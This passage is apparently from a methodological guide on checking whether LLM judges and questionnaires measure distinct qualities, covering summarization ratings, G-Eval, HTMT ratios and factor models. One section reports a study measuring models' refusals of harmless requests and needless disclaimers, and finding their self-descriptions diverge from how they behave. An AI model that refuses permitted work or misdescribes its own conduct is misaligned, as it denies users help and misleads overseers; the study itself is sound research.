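**Against other traits, other expert.** Each bold value should be higher than every other value in its row and column of the table's lower left block. Coherence passes, with 0.79 against a highest other value of 0.74, as do consistency (0.74 against 0.64) and relevance (0.79 against 0.74). Fluency fails because Expert 1's fluency marks correlate at 0.53 with Expert 2's fluency marks, but at 0.56 with Expert 2's marks for coherence, 0.64 for consistency and 0.74 for relevance. Expert 1's fluency ranking matches Expert 2's fluency ranking on about 104 of the 136 pairs, and Expert 2's relevance ranking on about 118.

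**Against other traits, same expert.** The comparison is now with the correlations in the two single-expert triangles. Coherence and relevance pass with 0.79 against 0.71, and consistency passes with 0.74 against 0.67. Fluency fails again because Expert 1's marks for fluency correlate at 0.59 with those for coherence and at 0.65 with those for relevance.

Across all three pairs of experts, the second and third criteria involve 72 comparisons each. Eight fail on the second, with one tie, and eight fail on the third. Seven of the eight failures on each criterion concern fluency. The other concerns coherence, on which Experts 1 and 3 correlate at 0.69. Expert 1's coherence marks correlate slightly more strongly with Expert 3's relevance marks (0.72), which fails the second criterion, and with Expert 1's own relevance marks (0.71), which fails the third.

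Xiao and colleagues read the table differently. They single out coherence and relevance because each expert's marks for the two correlate at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between experts on either one. They say only that agreement was lower for fluency. Both observations are correct, but a cell-by-cell reading shows that fluency has much more serious problems.

The fourth criterion, **pattern**, compares how the traits correlate with one another across experts. The six correlations fall in nearly the same order for Experts 1 and 3: coherence with relevance is highest, fluency with relevance is second, and coherence with consistency is lowest. The order differs for Expert 2, whose highest correlation is consistency with relevance at 0.67, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 for the other two experts.

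The rest of the matrix helps to locate the difference. Expert 2's relevance marks have ordinary correlations of 0.41 and 0.43 with the other experts' consistency marks, and these should be high if Expert 2 had an unusual idea of relevance. Expert 2's consistency marks, however, correlate at 0.55 and 0.57 with the other experts' relevance marks. Their average correlation with everything else the other two experts marked is 0.56, compared with 0.34 for Expert 1's consistency marks and 0.33 for Expert 3's. Expert 2's consistency marks seem to reflect something more general than consistency, which is a matter to raise with that expert and not a reason to rewrite the definition of relevance.

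### How much the failures prove

No single gap in this table is strong evidence on its own. By a common approximation, the 95% interval for a $\tau$ of 0.53 with 17 systems runs from about 0.23 to 0.74, and for a $\tau$ of 0.74 from about 0.53 to 0.86, so each interval just reaches the other estimate. A proper test would also have to account for the ranking that the two correlations share, which requires the systems' scores and not just the table. The fluency failures recur across pairs of experts, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but less than it seems to, because every cell is based on the same 17 systems.

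Random error in the marks does not explain fluency's poor showing, since its reliabilities are 0.95 to 0.97. The three experts more likely had different flaws in mind when they marked a sentence down. A shortage of flawed summaries is a less likely explanation. The rating thresholds that Xiao and colleagues estimated do imply that the experts gave about 80% to 86% of summaries full marks for fluency, so the ranking of systems depends on the flawed minority. But the same thresholds imply full marks for consistency even more often, at 86% to 89%, and the experts agreed well on consistency.

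Halo in individual experts does not explain the overlap among the traits either. It would make different traits correlate more within one expert's marks than between two experts' marks, but the averages over the full matrix are 0.47 within and 0.49 between. Whatever connects the four qualities is common to all three experts' marks. Systems that choose content well may also write well, or people may tend to form similar overall impressions. This matrix can't separate those two explanations because the three experts, like two LLM judges, are raters within one broad method.

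### The HTMT ratio

Going through 144 comparisons is tedious, and the criteria do not specify how many failures are too many. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2014), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed a single number for each pair of traits, the heterotrait-monotrait (HTMT) ratio. For traits $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar r_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{ii}\,\bar r_{jj}}},$$

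where $\bar r_{ij}$ is the average correlation between the measures of one trait and the measures of the other, and $\bar r_{ii}$ and $\bar r_{jj}$ are the average correlations among different measures of the same trait.

The formula has the same form as the correction for noise, with agreement between methods in place of reliability. Suppose every measure of trait $i$ has loading $\lambda_i$ on that trait, every measure of trait $j$ has loading $\lambda_j$, and the traits correlate at $\rho$. Measures of different traits then correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j\rho$ and measures of the same trait at $\lambda_i^2$ or $\lambda_j^2$, so the ratio is exactly $\rho$. A value near 1 means the scores do not separate the two traits. The usual limit is 0.85, or 0.90 for traits that are close in meaning.

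Xiao and colleagues report no HTMT ratios. The ones below come from applying the formula to their published rank correlations, with the three experts as the measures.

| Pair of traits | Average correlation between the traits | HTMT |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.48 | 0.77 |
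| Coherence and relevance | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The nine correlations between coherence and relevance average 0.654. The experts' agreement averages 0.763 on each trait, and 0.654 divided by 0.763 is 0.86. Fluency and relevance correlate less, at 0.562, but the experts' agreement on fluency averages only 0.52, which lowers the denominator to 0.63 and gives a ratio of 0.89. The two pairs therefore exceed the limit for different reasons. Coherence and relevance exceed it because the experts agree on each trait and their rankings on the two are similar. Fluency and relevance exceed it because the experts' fluency rankings agree less with one another, on average, than with the relevance rankings.

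For fluency, the experts need a better definition and some marked examples. For coherence and relevance, an evaluator could merge the two scores or add summaries that should score differently on the two, such as a well-organised summary of the wrong facts.

These ratios are rough, and the one for coherence and relevance is too close to the 0.85 limit for that limit to be decisive. Leaving out the correlations within a single expert changes the two highest ratios to 0.85 and 0.90. Converting the rank correlations to Pearson correlations, assuming the scores are roughly normal, raises both to about 0.92. The formula also assumes that all measures of a trait are equally good. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, consider this unlikely in most studies, and it isn't true of the fluency marks here. Their version uses geometric means instead of arithmetic means and gives 0.86 and 0.87.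 Henseler and colleagues tested limits of 0.85 and 0.90 in simulations, and both nearly always detected when two traits were really one, but those simulations had 100 to 1,000 observations and this matrix is based on only 17 systems.

The choice of unit matters here too. In a factor model that Xiao and colleagues fitted to the marks for individual summaries, the correlation between coherence and relevance is 0.86, the same as the ratio for systems, but the correlation between fluency and relevance is only 0.53. Fluency seems to predict relevance much more reliably for systems than for individual summaries. A developer could therefore drop either the fluency or the relevance score and lose little when ranking systems, but not when training on individual summaries.

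A halo shared by all the measures adds to both the numerator and the denominator and pushes the ratio towards 1, which is a bigger problem for LLM judges than for these experts. In the earlier example of nearly separate traits ($\rho = 0.25$), with a trait share of 0.4 and a halo share of 0.5, the ratio is $(0.1 + 0.5)/(0.4 + 0.5)$, or 0.67, if every measure has the same halo, as happens when the "methods" are several prompts to one judge. A low HTMT is therefore good evidence that scores separate two traits, but a high one may mean overlapping traits or a common halo, and a less similar method is needed to tell which.

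### G-Eval against the experts

Xiao and colleagues built a second matrix with such a method, G-Eval. It prompts a GPT model with the definition of one criterion and has the model generate evaluation steps, then a score. The block below compares the GPT-4 version's scores with the three experts' combined scores.

| | G-Eval coherence | G-Eval consistency | G-Eval fluency | G-Eval relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
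| **Expert coherence** | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| **Expert consistency** | 0.62 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Expert fluency** | 0.75 | 0.47 | **0.60** | 0.71 |
| **Expert relevance** | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.76** |

The diagonal looks fairly good on its own, since all four values are well above zero and one of them, 0.76, is close to the experts' agreement among themselves. But the first column shows that G-Eval's coherence score correlates more strongly with the experts' fluency and relevance scores (0.75 each) than with their coherence score (0.65). G-Eval's fluency score has the same problem, correlating at 0.72 with the experts' relevance score, 0.65 with coherence and 0.60 with fluency. Consistency and relevance pass the second criterion, relevance by only 0.01.

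Relevance then fails the third criterion, because G-Eval's scores for coherence and relevance correlate at 0.90. Only consistency passes the first three criteria. On average, different traits correlate at 0.71 within G-Eval's scores and at 0.52 within the experts' scores. G-Eval's scores correlate with the experts' at an average of 0.68 for the same trait and 0.63 for different traits. Knowing which trait a G-Eval score is meant to measure therefore adds little to what any G-Eval score shows about a system's general standing.

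Between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of G-Eval, scores with the same name correlate at 0.59 on average, and scores with different names at 0.56. With 17 systems, that gap is too small to count as a difference. Both versions have reliabilities of 0.90 or more across articles, so their scores are consistent but not specific to the qualities they are named for.

For this reason, SummaQA may be more useful than G-Eval's consistency score, even though it correlated slightly less with the experts' consistency scores. SummaQA tests how well a question-answering model can use the summary to fill in missing words. It responded to consistency alone, and Xiao and colleagues preferred it for measuring that quality. Metrics are usually chosen by their correlation with human scores for the same quality, which would have favored G-Eval. Newer data would be needed to show whether newer judges distinguish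 between their criteria any better.

### Two questionnaires, one respondent

In the summarization data, the experts measure the systems. Researchers have also used the matrix in its original setting, personality tests, with language models taking the tests instead of people.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, which measure the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A matrix needs many rows, but a single model is only one respondent, so they had each model answer under 1,250 different prompts, combining 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each model has its own matrix, with these simulated respondents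 as its rows.

They asked for a correlation of at least 0.60 between the two questionnaires on the same trait, and for same-trait correlations to exceed the corresponding different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average. The second rule is stricter than Campbell and Fiske's, which only requires the same-trait value to be higher. All correlations in the table are between one questionnaire and the other, averaged over the five traits.

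| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| PaLM 62B (no instruction training) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

Models without instruction training failed throughout, and among the others, larger models generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have passed if convergence were the only criterion. Its result also depends on which rule is used. Dividing its different-trait average by its same-trait average gives about 0.65, well below the HTMT limit, but it falls far short of the required difference of 0.40.

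A correlation of 0.90 is very high for two personality tests, but these two use similar methods. Both ask for agreement with short statements about oneself. A model that recognises "talkative" and "the life of the party" as near-synonyms will answer them alike under any given self-description, however it behaves otherwise. This result therefore lies much nearer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The two tests are also presented with the same introduction and answer scale, so a scale that draws higher ratings does so on both, which increases same-trait and different-trait correlations alike. The 1,250 rows are not independent respondents, because they were built from 50 self-descriptions. Serapio-García and colleagues judged the prompts too repetitive for a conventional factor analysis.

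Beyond the two questionnaires, they correlated the scores with 11 scales for related matters such as aggression and creativity, though these were questionnaires too. They also used trait adjectives to shift a model's personality to chosen levels, and found that the change showed up in the social media posts it wrote. The work was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In an announcement from St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García described the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world. The posts are evidence that one instruction can change both a model's answers and its writing, but they don't show whether the answers predict its behaviour when nobody has assigned it a personality.

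### Self-description against rated behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, from June 2026, addresses that question using a matrix in which each row is a model with no assigned character. Its questionnaire covers things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model rated 240 statements about itself 30 times. After factor analysis, 100 statements remained, grouped into five scales: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment), guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

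The accompanying comparison with the BFI was uninformative. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The study calls this table a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it has no validity diagonal because the two questionnaires have no trait in common.

The second comparison does have one. The 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, for 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges rated these answers on the same five qualities, though none rated models from its own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations below are across models.

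| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed on how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

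The questionnaire fails the first criterion, so the others hardly matter, but the third is still instructive. Self-reported guardedness correlates at −0.14 with human ratings of guardedness and at −0.64 with self-reported deference. A model's other self-reports predict what it reports about one quality far better than its behaviour does.

The self-reports are too reliable to explain the low correlations in the first column. The five scales have internal consistencies of 0.93 or higher, and each model's profile was nearly the same in both halves of the runs. The human ratings are much noisier, with model-level reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, which limits the maximum possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. Verbosity reaches 71% of its maximum and may be a real exception, although the 95% interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Guardedness has the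 most reliable human ratings, yet its correlation is slightly negative. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the word count of a model's answers, a measure that needs no raters.

A fairer objection is that the prompts gave the models too little chance to show each quality. Only four of the 20 prompts were aimed at any one scale, and a request for a restaurant recommendation does little to test caution. The correlation between self-report and human ratings rose to 0.35 on the four prompts aimed at guardedness but fell to −0.42 on the four aimed at responsiveness. With six to nine human ratings per model, neither figure is very reliable. A larger set of prompts could change the result for particular scales, but the average correlation of 0.09, with an upper limit of 0.18, would have to rise a great deal to approach the agreement between people and judges.

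The two personality studies contradict each other less than their main results appear to. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the assigned character within one model and compared two questionnaires of the same kind. The later study compared different models with no assigned character, and its methods were further apart. It also tested a smaller change of method, using 60 items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. Scores on these items correlated at −0.07 on average with scores on direct statements written for the same qualities, so changing the format was enough to reorder the models even though both formats are self-report. An evaluator who wants to know how cautious a model is should rate its answers rather than rely on a questionnaire, which measures how the model describes itself. That is a different construct and needs its own column in a matrix.

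For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59. If the judges had been the only check, the scale would have looked well supported. Controlling for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the answers raised the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings to 0.67, so both may reflect a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042 from a single test among five possible ones, and with 25 models the data are still compatible with one common factor behind all three methods.

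## Fitting models that separate trait, method and general factors

Reading a matrix cell by cell shows where scores fail to separate, but not how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the judge. Estimating those shares requires a statistical model, and most such models are forms of factor analysis.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved dimensions, or factors. In the simplest case, each score is a multiple of one factor plus a remainder that it shares with no other score:

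$$x_j = \lambda_j f + u_j.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_j$ is the loading. When the scores and the factor are standardised, the loading is the correlation between the score and the factor, and its square is the share of the score's variance that the factor explains. Two scores that depend on the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so the analysis can infer the loadings from the correlations. If a judge's marks for correctness, completeness and style correlate at 0.56 (correctness and completeness), 0.48 (correctness and style) and 0.42 (completeness and style), the loadings must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, since those are the only positive numbers with the right products. With three scores, loadings that fit can always be found this way, so the one-factor model can only really fail with four or more.

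An exploratory analysis lets every score load on every factor, and the researcher names the factors after seeing the pattern. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings are zero and can test that decision against the data. Analyses of multitrait-multimethod data are nearly always confirmatory, because the design specifies which scores share a trait and which share a method. Xiao and colleagues ran a confirmatory analysis of the summary ratings, in which each expert's coherence rating could load only on the coherence factor. The loadings were 0.97 to 1.00 for consistency but only 0.64 to 0.85 for relevance.

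### How many factors

An exploratory analysis needs a rule for how many factors to keep. The usual rules rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive dimension accounts for. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of scores and average 1. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above that average. But in any finite sample, unrelated scores also correlate slightly by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that the rule therefore regularly keeps too many factors.

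Parallel analysis measures the effect of chance by computing eigenvalues for many tables of random numbers the same size as the real data. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding random one. *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*, a study of a cultural competence questionnaire with 84 questions and 204 respondents, found at least ten eigenvalues above 1 but kept only four factors. The fourth eigenvalue was 2.91, above the random 95th percentile of 2.35, but the fifth was 2.22, below the corresponding 2.27.

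Parallel analysis can compare eigenvalues with either the average or the 95th percentile from random data. Using the average here would have kept six factors, the last two by margins of about 0.01 or less. *Risky Business* reports that parallel analysis consistently beats the Kaiser rule, but that an evaluation of the 95th percentile found no clear advantage over the average. It seems best to report the number of factors under both thresholds.

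This protection matters more for small AI datasets than for questionnaires. The summarization matrix has 12 scores for each of 17 systems, and random numbers in a dataset of that size would typically give a first eigenvalue between 2.5 and 3.

### A worked example with two judges

Neither rule identifies what a factor represents, and for LLM judges that is the harder problem. The standard model for a matrix, as *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) presents it, gives every score a trait factor, a method factor and an error. Leaving out the constant,

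$$y_{tm} = \lambda_{tm} T_t + \gamma_{tm} M_m + e_{tm},$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $M_m$ the method factor, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are their loadings. Despite its name, a method factor varies over answers. It represents how much a particular judge likes an answer for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Suppose two judges score correctness and style, all trait and method loadings are 0.6, and the true correlation between the two traits is 0.3. Then 36% of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 36% from the judge and 28% from error. The table shows the resulting correlations between scores, first when the judges' method factors are independent and then when they correlate at 0.8.

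| Comparison | Calculation | Independent judges | Judges with shared leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different traits, same judge | 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Same trait, different judges | 0.36 + 0.36 × (0 or 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Different traits, different judges | 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.36 × (0 or 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.40 |

As with the shared halo described earlier, the judges with shared leanings pass Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. The independent judges fail the third (0.36 against 0.47), although they recognise correctness and style at least as well.

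Counting factors would not have helped either. If one of these judges marked five such traits, the marks would all correlate at 0.47, the first eigenvalue would be 2.87, and the other four would be 0.53. With a reasonable number of answers, both the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis would give one factor, even though there are five traits.

### General factors

A bifactor model treats such data more carefully. Every score loads on a general factor, and groups of scores also load on specific factors, which are usually uncorrelated with the general one and with each other. A common summary is omega hierarchical, the share of the variance of the total score that the general factor explains:

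$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_{gj}\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j x_j\right)},$$

where $\lambda_{gj}$ is the loading of score $j$ on the general factor. Cronbach's alpha, the more familiar coefficient, does not separate the general factor's variance from that of the specific factors. In the simulations of *Reliability Estimation in Multidimensional Scales*, alpha overstated the strength of the general factor, except when general loadings were high and specific ones very small, while omega hierarchical came close to the true value.

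Omega hierarchical measures how far a total score reflects one dimension. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* cites a value of 0.81 for that questionnaire as support for a strong general factor of distress. The five marks from the single judge above also give 0.81, but about 77% of their general factor is the judge's leaning and 23% is real overlap among the traits. A second method is needed to tell whether the dimension is quality, halo or something else.

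### The main multitrait-multimethod models

Three models dominate the literature, and they differ mainly in how they treat methods.

| Model | How it represents methods | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, correlated methods | One factor per method, and these factors may correlate | Method factors are unrelated to traits |
| Correlated uniquenesses | No method factors, but the leftover parts of scores from one method may correlate | Different methods share nothing except the traits |
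| Correlated traits, one method fewer | Method factors for every method except a chosen reference | The reference method defines each trait |

The first model is the closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because of convergence failures and impossible results such as negative variances. Both occur even with data simulated from the model itself. *Rank-deficiencies in a reduced information latent variable model* (2019) traces such failures to rank deficiencies, which mean that the data lack enough independent information to determine every parameter.

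The worked example shows that a model can have more correlations than unknowns and still lack a unique solution. A grid of three traits and three methods gives 36 correlations for 24 unknowns (18 loadings, three trait correlations and three method correlations). But if all trait loadings are equal, all method loadings are equal, and each set of factors has a single common correlation, the 36 correlations take only three distinct values, for four unknowns. Many solutions then fit perfectly. Each row below exactly reproduces the correlations for judges with shared leanings.

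| Solution | Trait loading | Correlation between traits | Method loading | Correlation between judges' method factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Independent judges | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Unrelated traits | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Adding more answers, traits or judges of the same kind would not help. Real loadings are rarely exactly equal, but when they are close, many solutions fit almost equally well, and the software may fail to converge or may estimate negative variances.

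The correlated-uniqueness model usually converges because it excludes shared method effects. On these data it would give the estimates in the second row, which greatly overstate how well the judges measure the traits and double the correlation between the traits. *A critique of the correlated trait-correlated method and correlated uniqueness models* (Lance, Noble and Scullen, 2002) therefore recommends it only as a fallback. Convergence is a poor reason to prefer it for LLM judges, whose errors are known to correlate. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proves a similar limit for its own method, which estimates how far judges share errors with the reference measures used to check them. An extra factor that affects judges and references equally adds to the estimated trait variance and leaves the estimated error correlation unchanged.

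Adding a human rater resolves the ambiguity if the human's leanings are independent of the judges'. Suppose the human's loadings are also 0.6. A judge and the human then correlate at 0.36 on the same trait and 0.11 on different traits, and the ratio of the second to the first is the true trait correlation, 0.3. The two judges' same-trait and different-trait correlations differ by 0.252, which equals the squared trait loading times (1 − 0.3), so the squared loading is 0.36. The rest of the judges' agreement, 0.29, must be shared leaning. The ratio would be 0.3 for any human loading that was the same for both traits. If people and judges share a leaning, for instance towards long answers, the calculation again counts it as trait.

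The third model contrasts the other methods with a reference method. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* describes it as a regression that predicts the error-free part of each other method's score from the error-free part of the reference score. The residuals become the method factors. The reference should be the method the researcher trusts most or the one least like the others. One study of gifted children used a battery of ability tests as the reference for ratings by parents, teachers and the children themselves. For AI systems, the natural references are expert marks or verifiable checks.

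The drawback is that "correctness" now means correctness as the experts mark it, including their halo effect. In the worked example, the human's error-free marks would explain 25% of the variance in a judge's error-free marks, although the trait accounts for half of that variance. The judge looks worse because half of the human's own error-free variance comes from the human's leaning rather than the trait.

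*Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) argues that researchers should choose a model based on how the methods were obtained. Students picked at random to rate a lecturer are interchangeable, so a model can give them equal loadings and independent method factors. A child's own report and a parent's report are structurally different and require a reference method. By this reasoning, random paraphrases of a judge's prompt are interchangeable methods, and a judge, an expert and a unit test are structurally different ones.

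Ignoring the distinction can change what a trait factor means. Geiser and colleagues describe a study of quality of life in which the specific factor for mental health collapsed: four of its five loadings were not significant, and its estimated variance was negative. After the researchers dropped it, the "general" factor became a mental health factor. In simulations, models with a factor for every method and unconstrained loadings had this problem more often when the methods were structurally different. If the factor for human raters collapsed in an AI study, the trait factor would similarly represent the trait as humans rate it, even though nobody had chosen that definition.

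Marsh and colleagues analyze the matrix without splitting it into trait and method factors. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate the correlations among the combinations with measurement error removed, and test each of Campbell and Fiske's criteria on those correlations, with standard errors. They demonstrated this with five motivation and achievement traits across five school subjects, using data from 18,047 students. An evaluator of AI answers could do the same by giving each judge several checklist items per trait, which would correct for noise but not for shared biases.

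### What good fit leaves open

Researchers usually judge a confirmatory model by its fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model reproduces the data than a model in which no scores correlate, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, and lower is better. The four-factor model of the expert summary ratings had a CFI of 0.999 and an RMSEA of 0.047, both excellent by common standards.

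The correlations between the model's factors were nevertheless 0.51 to 0.86. These values are compatible with good fit because the model leaves the correlations free. If the experts had treated coherence and relevance as one quality, the model could have fitted just as well, with a correlation near 1 between the two. Good fit therefore supports grouping the marks under four names, but how distinct the four factors are depends on the correlations between them. A calculation from the published correlations shows that a single dimension could account for about 72% of the factors' variance. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that models of this kind can fit acceptably and still hide a common factor.

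A direct way to test whether two factors are distinct is to fix their correlation at 1 and check whether the model fits significantly worse. With 1,700 summaries, though, even factors with a true correlation of 0.95 might be judged distinct. It is more informative to check whether the correlation's whole confidence interval lies below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.85.

Fit is also a weak guide for choosing among models. In simulations by Geiser and colleagues, common fit criteria often failed to detect models that were wrong for the data. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* notes that the usual fit statistics favour bifactor models, which are flexible, even when they overfit. The three solutions for the worked example fit identically, so no fit index can distinguish them.

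### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits variance without estimating a loading for every score. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory has a single error term, whereas generalizability theory divides error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions. A first study estimates how much error each source contributes, and a second, called a decision study, uses those estimates to predict the precision of designs not yet run.

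In the worked example, the model divides the variance in each mark into a general part (some answers score higher on every trait with every judge), a part specific to the trait, a part specific to the judge, and a remainder. These parts can be calculated from the three kinds of correlation by subtraction.

| Part of the variance | Independent judges | Judges with shared leanings |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.11 | 0.40 |
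| Specific to the trait | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specific to the judge | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Remainder | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The calculation is more stable than the factor model because it does not divide the general part between overlapping traits and shared leanings. This also limits what it can show. The judge-specific part fell from 0.36 to 0.07 only because the judges' leanings moved into the general part, but the fall looks like an improvement in the judges.

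Most applications to LLM judges so far deal with one trait at a time and are better at planning a study than at testing validity. Anand treats systems as the thing to measure. For a design with $n_i$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance in comparing systems is

$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right).$$

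The four variances represent how much systems' relative standing changes with the judge ($\sigma_{sj}^2$), with the prompt ($\sigma_{si}^2$), with the combination of the two ($\sigma_{sij}^2$), and from run to run ($\sigma_e^2$). Adding prompts reduces the error from every source except the first, which is why reliability with a single judge has the ceiling described earlier. Under MT-Bench's own scoring protocol, two judges with 30 prompts and one judge with 77 prompts both reached a reliability of 0.75, but one judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. Changing the protocol improved reliability more than adding judges did. On the same prompts, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 10-point scale and reference answers raised the systems' share of the variance from 4.8% to 8.4% and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 from 18 to 3.

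Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied the error in an average safety rating. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in that average, their disagreement over particular answers for another 16.7%, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

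The two studies count different things as error. A judge that is equally strict with every system shifts Messing's average but changes neither Anand's ranking nor any correlation in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. An evaluator who needs to know what fraction of answers is safe therefore has to compare the judges' averages as well as their correlations. Messing also notes that the framework covers reliability, and that checking whether the judges are right requires outside evidence.

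### Reliability statistics from a single judge

Some evaluators try to avoid using a second judge by computing a reliability coefficient from one judge's marks. Zhu found three statistics that mislead when used this way. The first is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no marks. As described earlier, this coefficient was the same for the judge as for error-free verdicts. The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient to 0.52. It would have averaged 0.47 if the errors had been independent. In simulations, a judge with a 20% error rate scored slightly higher (0.457) than one with a 10% error rate (0.451), because the answers it marked varied more in quality.

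The other two statistics can be mistaken for the rate at which a judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision, which was 92.8% with a pass mark of five of the ten elements. The dependability index, from generalizability theory, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. It was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for error-free verdicts, so the judge scored higher than a perfect marker would. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for error-free verdicts. It treats the ten elements as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in which elements were sampled as error, which is appropriate for an exam board but not for checking a judge.

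Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on correct labels too, and reporting the judge's error rate for each line of the checklist. In the study, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and a developer could use this to decide which lines to rewrite. The study covered one judge and 13 questions, and its task was closer to finding sentences than to weighing facts. The error rates may therefore not apply to other judges or tasks, but the argument about the statistics does not depend on them.

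### Can correlations show what a test measures?

All the models so far work from patterns of agreement. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) makes such patterns secondary by defining a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Correlations alone establish neither condition. The two judges in the worked example agree at 0.65, and their agreement would be just as high if the traits fully caused it.

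One reply is that defining validity does not provide a way to detect it, and that correlations are still useful evidence, mostly against validity. If correctness were the main cause of two judges' correctness marks, the marks would correlate strongly across a varied set of answers. A weak correlation is therefore evidence against the validity of at least one judge's marks, but a strong correlation could have several explanations.

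*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defends a broader idea of validity, as a judgment about what scores mean and how people use them, including the social consequences. Xiao and colleagues follow this view. It suits AI evaluation in one respect, since the same correctness score may be good enough to rank systems but too easy to exploit as a training target. Borsboom and colleagues would treat that exploitability as a matter of use, separate from what the score measures. The separation seems helpful here, because a developer would fix a score that measures the wrong thing differently from one that fails when used as a training target.

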